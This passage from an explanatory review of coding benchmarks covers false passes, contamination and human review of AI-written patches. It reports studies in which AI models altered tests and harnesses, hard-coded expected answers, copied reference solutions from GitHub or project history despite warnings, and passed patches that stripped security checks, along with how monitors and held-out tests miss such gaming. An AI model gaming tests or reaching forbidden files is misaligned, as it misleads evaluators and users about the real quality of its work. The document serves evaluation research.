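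A strict test rejects many right programs, but seldom all of them. A generator that studies the project may pass by following its naming habits to the expected name, or by adding a related feature that nobody asked for. Some reviewers may also have called a task broken too quickly. These explanations are consistent with real skill, and newer models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would want.

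A generator can also pass such a test because the answer was in its training data. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task statement does not clearly specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on this task, recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. When two generators write equally good programs, strict tests will favour the one trained on the project's later code. The false-fail rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the tests, so no single correction can repair every score on a leaderboard.

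## Passing by exploiting the test or recalling the answer

A genuine attempt can pass by accident when no test covers its mistake. In *test gaming*, also called reward hacking, the generator passes without doing the work the task requires. In *recall*, it reproduces a solution from its training data. A recalled program may be correct, but it is poor evidence of how the generator would do on a new task. The harness records all three as passes, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

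| | What happened | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental false pass | A genuine attempt contains a mistake that the tests miss | Further tests that the program fails |
| Test gaming | The generator took a shortcut around the task | The record of the trial, or code written for particular test cases |
| Recall | The generator reproduced a known solution | Details in its output that nothing in the task supplied |

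In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass a violation only if the trial record shows how the generator got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. If the solution is not genuine but some of this evidence is missing, they call the pass unearned rather than a violation.

Language models applied this standard to 3,810 passing trials. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 39 trials. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models gave the same label for all 31. The check leaves out the 8 trials the researchers disagreed about, which are probably the hardest to judge.

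### Kinds of gaming and how common they are

A generator can write a program that gives right answers for known test cases and few others. It can read the grading tests, or alter the tests or the harness. It can also find a finished solution in the environment or online and copy it.

The developers of the Qwen models looked for such behaviour in trials from their own training. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, gives these figures for a model that passed 60.0% of its trials overall:

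| Behaviour | Share of trials | Pass rate in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

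Of these behaviours, only retrieving a solution was associated with a much higher pass rate. Searching a project's history was less useful than it might have been, because the team had already removed later versions of the code from it. Generators may also take shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rates in the table. Some of these behaviours can be legitimate, since programmers often read a project's history to understand its code.

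Copying had a large effect on SWE-Bench Pro results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the passes had depended on copying. Copying may also help explain how models passed so many of the benchmark's broken tasks, because a copied reference solution passes even an unfair test.

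Luo and colleagues compared successive models on SWE-Bench Pro, using only tasks that every compared model from the same company had passed. The share of these tasks with at least one violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved a reference solution that was still in the project's history.

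The trials did not all have the same access to the network or to that history, which partly explains these differences. The pass rate can also fall when a model stops gaming the tests. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Luo and colleagues had found violations in Fable 5's passes on 12 of them. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the newer model was worse at programming.

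A gaming rate also depends on the opportunities for gaming that a benchmark offers. Luo and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of trials on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that o3 could see how the first benchmark calculated scores. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks in which they control these opportunities.

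### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tasks in which no program can both follow the task statement and pass the tests. They started from 103 programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model change the tests. In one version of each task, a single expected answer is wrong, as if a test required 2 + 2 to be 5. In the other, two tests expect different answers from the same call. For the SWE-bench tasks, they kept a changed test suite only if it rejected both the gold patch and the unchanged program.

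The generator could see and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests. It was instructed to follow the statement, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any test that contradicted the statement. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems whose tests contained one wrong answer.

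Claude models and Qwen3-Coder exploited the tests mostly by altering them. OpenAI's models also wrote code that treated the tested inputs specially or interfered with the comparison between actual and expected answers.

This design gives unusually clear evidence of a violation, but it measures behaviour only when a genuine solution cannot pass. Violations could be much rarer on ordinary tasks. The design also misses failed attempts at gaming the tests, and it can't show what the generator intended. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the behaviour required by an altered test by saying it would keep older programs working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

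They also used the passing trials, which were all known violations, to test how well language models detect gaming. These models caught 86% to 89% of violations on the contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where changes can involve many files.

### Held-out tests and judges

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, kept the tasks solvable but made gaming easy. They used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and put the visible tests and the testing program in the generator's working folder. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the generator. To detect gaming, they used these held-out tests, recorded edits to the test files, and had language models judge each submission. A person reviewed the suspicious cases.

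On 145 problems with clear statements and fair tests, the reviewers found outright gaming in 0.7% of submissions by OpenAI's Codex agent, 2.1% by Claude Code and 0.7% by Gemini CLI. The tests for the other nine problems rejected some valid answers. Codex wrote the expected answers into its programs on four of these problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large. An unfair test can thus fail a valid solution and also make the generator more likely to game it.

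Held-out tests usually expose a program that has only stored the visible answers, because it fails on new inputs. But they also flagged a few genuine programs that failed on one unusual case, and they did not catch three Claude programs whose rough methods happened to work on every test. They also cannot detect a copied solution, because a correct program passes however the generator obtained it.

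The best language-model judges did well on the clear problems. GPT-5 caught all the known cases and wrongly flagged one submission. However, the 308 submissions in this comparison included only 12 known cases, and people had not checked every submission that the detectors cleared. The submissions were also short programs, so this result does not contradict the much lower detection rates on SWE-bench.

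### The gap between visible and held-out tests

The benchmark in Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, uses held-out tests to put a number on the problem. It has 30 tasks that each ask for a complete system, from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests check combinations of features that the statement already requires. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

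```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed
```

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It produced a program that stored the results of the visible tests and compiled nothing. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software that chose between versions discarded it because it passed fewer visible tests.

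Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they read. More often, features that worked individually failed when combined. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its parts did not share the information they needed. By the definitions used here, that is an accidental false pass. The gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overstate quality, but finding the cause requires reading the code.

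Gaps were larger for larger systems. The 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of programs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, but code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Making more complex tests visible cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on one database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task. A small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, since the held-out tests don't cover everything either. A copied or recalled solution could also pass both suites and leave no gap.

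### Planted opportunities

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a notice that its contents are for checking the benchmark. Monitoring software records any access to the planted files, so no judge has to interpret the trial. The researchers tested five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings.

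| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

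The monitoring covers only the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower limit on all kinds of gaming. But the rates could overstate how often passes are gamed, because a generator may open a file without using it or without passing the task. In one trial without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

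Which models game the most depends on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models, all except Gemini, on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie samples. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A model's gaming rate on one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour when the opportunity to game is different.

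### Whether instructions help

Telling a generator not to game the tests usually helped, but how much it helped depended heavily on the wording. With planted files, a general warning cut the rate of gaming by roughly half for four of the five models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase was small enough to be chance. Naming the forbidden files worked much better for every model. Evaluators can name only the opportunities they already know about, so Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case.

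On ImpossibleBench's contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tasks under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report a faulty test. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still gamed 33%. Stricter instructions made less difference on the SWE-bench tasks, where they lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

Letting the generator end the trial by asking for a person to step in was more effective there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option also slightly lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

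An earlier study, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in text-based games. Forbidding exploits made them less common but did not eliminate them. In one experiment, models played several games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. A model that had used an exploit once almost always used it again.

### When the tests are also the training signal

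Developers also use tests to train generators, in a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The generator attempts a task several times, and the harness tests each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make outputs like the passing ones more likely. Training therefore reinforces whatever produced a wrong program that passes, and discourages a correct solution that fails.

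A simplified example shows how quickly a shortcut can spread. Suppose a generator uses a shortcut in 1% of its trials and the shortcut always passes, while its genuine attempts pass 20% of the time. If developers train the generator to imitate only the passing trials, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by five. If the genuine attempts get no better, the shortcut's share of trials grows from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. Real training is more complicated, but it also rewards shortcuts that pass. A mistake that passes by accident should spread less easily, because it will usually be useless on other tasks.

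The error formula in the previous section used a single rate for the share of wrong programs that pass. That rate may be much higher after a generator is trained on similar tests, even if the tests stay the same, so a pass would be weaker evidence that a program is correct. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), first published in June 2026 and revised in November, examines how often training environments reward wrong programs. In the revised version, Claude Sonnet 4 attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by trying to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem. It succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%). The June version had reported 14, but on three of them every passing patch was the gold patch itself. The stronger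 Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the tasks across three runs.

For this count, Rajan included any passing patch that behaved differently from the gold patch on some input, so some of the differences may have been harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when Rajan counted only differences on inputs described in the issue. The attackers could also see part of the gold patch, unlike a generator in training. When Rajan hid that part from Sonnet 5.5, the model's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

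To find out whether tests had rewarded wrong patches in practice, Rajan examined trials that developers had used to train an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests. Of 873 patches compared with the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the issue. A language model classified most of these differences as harmless or unclear, and 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. The share classified as wrong was 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a sample from a third, Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these classifications, and two reviews of the first set by different models agreed only moderately.

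One of the wrong patches contained a special rule for the exact case in its test. Another removed security checks from a login system. Writing better tests to reject such patches was difficult. In one experiment, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote for this purpose failed on the gold patch. A language-model judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

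Rajan does not claim that these errors harmed the trained models. The audit cites *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on short Python problems that found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tests. This is evidence against large harm from ordinary gaps in the tests, but it doesn't show what happens when a generator finds a shortcut that works on many tasks.

The Qwen team tried to stop such shortcuts during training by removing tasks with unclear statements or unsuitable tests and by monitoring the record of each trial. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by gaming fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved without gaming rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all trials, the total pass rate fell by almost eight points even though the model had improved.

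### Evidence that models remember the answers

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a generator's training data. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from popular public projects. The record of a trial may not show it, so researchers often check for contamination by questioning the model separately.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the statement for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the gold patch and 15 turns per task to draw out details from each model. One language model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one patch from a short fragment of the issue, Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini gave the details of another patch from the task's identifier alone.

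OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered. The questioning also shows only that a model can produce the answer when prompted persistently. The model may not use that memory while solving the task.

GPT-5.2's trials provide more direct evidence. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, a Django task that requires the `edit_only` parameter, it recalled the parameter and predicted in its written reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This looks like knowledge of Django's later releases, which the model could have had without seeing the benchmark. The other 30 solutions may also owe something to skill or good guesses.

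Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured recall more systematically. They gave models a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, without access to the project, then added more fragments in later rounds. People checked whether each answer contained correct details that were not in the prompt. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed clear evidence of leaked data. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled details of the patch or tests.

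The researchers then disguised the projects to see how much familiarity affected scores. Their software reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with the largest fall for a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming had by far the largest effect of the four changes. In one Django task, the agent reached the same patch in both versions, but needed 217 actions in the disguised project and 37 in the original.

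A disguise could also make any project harder to understand, because good names help a reader who has never seen the code. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If its score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, which is about the size of the chance error. The result therefore fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Familiarity with a project is also broader than memory of one answer, and it is useful in real programming.

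Comparing passing patches with the gold patch is another way to look for recall. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity on two of its groups of tasks and concluded that the models had not copied from memory word for word. But *PatchBench* (2026) gives an example in which a changed error message and an added comment made two closely related patches look very different. A match can also mislead. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the gold patch, 31% of the passing patches matched the gold patch. The model may have remembered them, or the shortest patch that passed may have been the correct fix.

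### Why recall helps most with unstated details

If a task's statement contains everything the tests check, recalling the answer mainly saves a skilled generator time. Recall matters far more in tasks like the `edit_only` one, where the statement leaves out a detail that skill alone may not supply.

Suppose that all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI did not audit are sound, and that a generator solves 90% of the sound tasks and 10% of the 82 that OpenAI found defective. It would score 77%. If it had memorized the missing details for half of the 82 and solved all of those, its score would rise to 84%. That gain is far larger than most differences between neighbouring entries on the leaderboard, but the generator would be no better at programming.

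### Remedies and what they cost

Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero on ImpossibleBench, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because the generator lost useful feedback. Letting the generator read the tests but not change them kept most of that feedback. This stopped the generator from altering tests, which was the main problem with Claude Opus 4.1, but not from fitting programs to them. Hiding the tests also does not stop a generator from copying or remembering a solution, as SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro show.

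Isolation makes copying harder. In the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, the harness cuts off the network except for the connection to the model, and the project's history no longer contains the fix. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 trials. After each trial, the harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there, so any other changes the generator made have no effect. Dan and colleagues describe trials in which a model that couldn't download a library made a fake version of it outside its patch. These trials passed in the original environment and failed in the fresh copy.

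Evaluators have to close every route to the solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) disabled internet access for SWE-Bench Pro but found that the environments could still contain later versions of the code. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route can leave the same information available by another, so they run new trials after each repair. Isolation also makes the task less realistic, since programmers normally look things up, and it cannot remove what a model learned in training. On the repaired benchmark, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models they tested came out, so recall may have contributed to that score. Some of the tests are also still weak. Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

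Private tasks are the most direct protection against recall, but experts have to write them, and outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and *canary strings*, unusual pieces of text that developers can search for when removing benchmarks from their training data. Canary strings work only if developers do the filtering.

Some benchmarks add new tasks from recent projects and test each model on tasks created after its release. Each batch is small, and Chen, Yang and colleagues note that it may not cover the full range of programming problems. With 110 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Scores from different months are also hard to compare because they come from different tasks.

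Tasks written from scratch at first have no published solution for a model to find or remember, and their writers can design tests to fit them. Rajan's attack succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE. Rajan separately checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong, compared with the 43.5% that TestJack refuted. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it showed a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed.

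New tasks also lose their protection once they are public. *TensorBench* (2026) warns that its task descriptions, tests and successful patches can enter later training data. Creating a replacement set of 150 tasks would take over 6,000 hours of work at the rate Cognition reports for FrontierCode, which is more than 40 hours per task.

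## What a passed test suite does not measure

Even if every correct program passes a benchmark's tests and every incorrect one fails, a pass shows only that the program does what the task asks. Programmers also care how the program does it, because other people will have to read the code, run it safely and change it later.

One FrontierCode task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to replace the code that prints warnings throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of a multi-line warning will go there. Lu and colleagues explain that under the grading criteria, this is a reason to block the patch.

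### Qualities that tests rarely check

Other automatic checks can cover some of what functional tests leave out.

| Quality | Possible automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Attack the running program in known ways | Attacks nobody tried |
| Speed | Time the program on inputs of several sizes | Slow cases outside those inputs |
| Formatting | Run the project's own style checker | Whether the code is clear |
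| Tests supplied with a patch | Run them on the old code, where they should fail | Other faults the tests would let through |
| Restraint | Limit which files and how many lines may change | Needless changes within the limits |
| Readability and fit with the codebase | Count complex or duplicated code | Whether the design makes sense |
| Documentation | Check that it exists | Whether it is accurate and useful |
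| Ease of later change | Have an agent make a further change, then test the result | Every other change someone might want |

FrontierCode uses checks for formatting, supplied tests and restraint, and a language model to judge readability and fit. *SWE Atlas* applies a simple form of mutation testing to an agent's tests by replacing the code they cover with an empty stand-in. *SWE-NFI* (2026) turns five qualities other than correctness into 92 rules that a program can apply.

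A benchmark can miss many security flaws even when a check is available. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve generated code. It cites BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, in which attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own experiments on another benchmark, SusVibes, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

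A generator can also improve a quality score without improving the code. Kadam had four models revise their programs using warnings from an analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. The number of warnings fell, but a language-model judge rated every model's revised code lower.

### Building on an agent's code

*SWE-CI* (2026) defines maintainability as whether the program still works after future changes, so tests can measure it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used this idea to compare code written by agents and people. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent write new ones. The new code had to pass the tests for existing behaviour without already solving the benchmark task. An agent then attempted each task twice, once with the agent's functions and once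 with the human ones.

Success rates were lower with agent-written code than with human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Across all tasks and models, only one of the two attempts succeeded in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of those it was the attempt based on human-written code. Each attempt ran only once, so chance explains many individual differences, but chance alone would have split the cases about evenly.

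Common measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the agent's code checked inputs and handled errors. The existing tests had missed these changes in behaviour, so part of the gap comes from incomplete tests and not from poor design. The models may also have seen the human code in training, which would make that code easier for them to work with.

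### Would maintainers merge the patches?

The most direct comparison between tests and human review is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). "PR" stands for pull request, and "main" is the official version of a project's code. METR hired four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR counted 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. It included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches.

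The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who had written them. They were to apply their usual standards but ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. They could not run the project's tests or style checks, but they knew that the patches had passed an automatic grader.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that their projects had merged months or years earlier, and they accepted 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the highest score a generator could expect, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores with this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for inconsistent reviews.

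Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example wordy or out of line with the project's standards. The first two are false passes, so better tests could close part of the gap. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had only quality problems, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

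In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the issues. Correcting for such errors hardly changed the results, although METR had not chosen these patches at random.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. The study also provides no direct evidence about models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

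An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (August 2025), looked at larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Passing patches affected, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests | 4 |
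| Poor or missing documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing patch. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have saved time. Four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, the chance of finding none in four would be about 6%. The August study also counted missing tests as a fault, while the March study ignored them.

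### Review comments as tests

A human review is slow and hard to repeat. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, turned some of the requirements that reviewers raise into tests. They built each of the benchmark's 303 tasks as follows:

1. A language model extracted requests from review comments on real pull requests. The system dropped requests about formatting, naming, documentation or tests alone, and any too vague to check.
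2. An agent looked for a place in a related project where the same requirement would make sense, and planted a bug there.
3. The agent wrote a functional test for the bug and a separate *constraint test* for the reviewer's requirement.
4. It wrote two fixes, one that passed only the functional test and one that passed both. These showed that a program could fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that it was possible to do both.
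5. A language model screened the tasks, and people inspected all those that remained.

In one task, a program that exports tables should report an error when it encounters an unsupported data type. The functional test checks that it reports the error, and the constraint test checks that the error message names the data type, which helps a user find the problem.

Each model saw the issue and a written description of the constraint, but neither test.

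| Model | Passed the functional test | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 644 | 423 |

Of the 644 patches that fixed the bug, 221 (34.3%) broke the constraint, even though the models had been given a description of it. When He and colleagues left out the description, the share was about 49%. Some constraints are hard to guess, so a generator can't fairly be blamed for all of those failures, and the 34.3% is a fairer measure.

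Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary programming. SWE-Gate includes only tasks in which a plausible fix could break the constraint, whereas on many real tasks an obvious fix would meet all the reviewers' requirements. The system also discarded comments it could not turn into tests, so SWE-Gate leaves out much of what maintainers mean by code quality.

### When maintainers disagree

The maintainers in METR's March study rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged. Their standards may have changed since then, or they may have disagreed with the earlier reviewers. The adjusted gap between test scores and acceptance varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

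Disagreement about small details does not explain the whole gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready, and about 85% of the gold patches scored at least 80%. When METR used this easier standard instead of acceptance, the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

Reviewers can also be too lenient, so a merge does not guarantee good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents claimed to make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Tests and reviewers can each catch some faults that the other misses.

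### Letting the generator revise its work

Human developers normally read the comments on a rejected patch and try again. The agents in METR's studies did not get that chance, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the faults. The SWE-Gate results support this for GPT-5.5, which passed both tests on 52.8% of the tasks when the constraint was described and 41.3% when it was not. But the other three models fixed fewer bugs when they had the extra requirement to meet.

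Repairs after a failure can be slow. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models develop software in stages and gave them feedback when their programs failed stated requirements. The best model completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, but the 12 models together fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections, and some repairs broke features that had worked before. Failed stages tend to be the hard ones, and their faults were in how the program behaved, so a request to rename a function or add documentation should be much easier to satisfy.

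*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) evaluates revisions more directly, using tests based on 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests. An agent revises each patch using comments from an automatic reviewer, and the tests check whether the revision fixes the problems that the human reviewers raised. As in SWE-Gate, this works only for comments that can be written as tests.

### Are coding benchmarks misaligned?

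In a June 2026 position paper from Tessl, Gorinova and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks no longer fit the way people use coding agents. They object that a single score is attributed to the model even though it also depends on the scaffold, and that it does not show which part of the system to improve. They also object to tests based on one human solution, which can reject other valid designs and reveal little about the quality of any design. They want benchmarks to report the whole set-up, accept different solutions and test components separately. They think the hardest problem is specifying what software should do without dictating how to write it.

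Their main premise is that a benchmark score covers only a small part of software work. They cite data on 456,000 pull requests by agents. Projects accepted 35% to 64% of these, depending on the agent, while leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. Acceptance rates and benchmark scores measure different things, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and which results to submit. Acceptance rates also vary with the sample. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, though only 43.04% of those by GitHub's Copilot. METR's March study is better evidence for the premise, because the maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests.

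Gorinova and colleagues write that many benchmarks grade a program by its closeness to a single human solution. This is true of SWE-bench only where the tests depend on details of that solution, called the gold patch, as in the pylint task. OpenAI found many such tests among the hard tasks it audited, but METR found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of the issues it checked. Neither sample represents the whole benchmark.

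A benchmark can also be useful without measuring the whole job. Gorinova and colleagues accept this and compare it to software testing, where programmers test both the parts and the complete system. It still matters how well a pass rate predicts the other qualities. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 systems using automatic checks and ratings by language models. Systems that passed more checks tended to produce higher-rated work, but the relationship was loose. Check results had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of the finished work and 0.40 with ratings of tool use, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 15 systems, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

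A benchmark that grades more of the job can also show larger differences between generators. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter requirements for design and thoroughness than version 1.1. For example, an agent told about a bug in one part of a program may have to fix the same bug elsewhere. Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both. The new tasks also require larger changes, so the stricter requirements alone do not explain the wider spread.

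## The properties of software tasks that make automatic tests work

Automatic tests make mistakes, but they can grade thousands of attempts without a human judge. Programming is one of the few kinds of work that can be graded this way, because most programming tasks share certain properties. Some software tasks lack one of these properties, and the difficulty of evaluating them shows what each property contributes.

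### Output that runs and a goal that allows many solutions

A computer can run a program, so a test harness can check what the program does regardless of how it is written. Without this property, evaluators would still depend on text-similarity scores such as BLEU. Some of a programmer's work produces nothing to run. For example, nobody can test a plan for splitting a large application into smaller services until someone builds the services, and the results would then depend on the builder's work as well as the plan.

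It must also be possible to state the goal without describing a particular solution. For example, if the goal is "Return the list in ascending order", the same tests can check any sorting method. When the goal is tied to one solution, correct programs fail, as happened when the pylint tests required a function named `get_annotation`.

An unclear request, such as one for a "less confusing" settings page, lacks this property. A tester has nothing to check until someone decides what would count as an improvement, and that decision is a large part of the work. Even benchmark builders often get this decision wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-Bench Pro.

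### The test oracle problem

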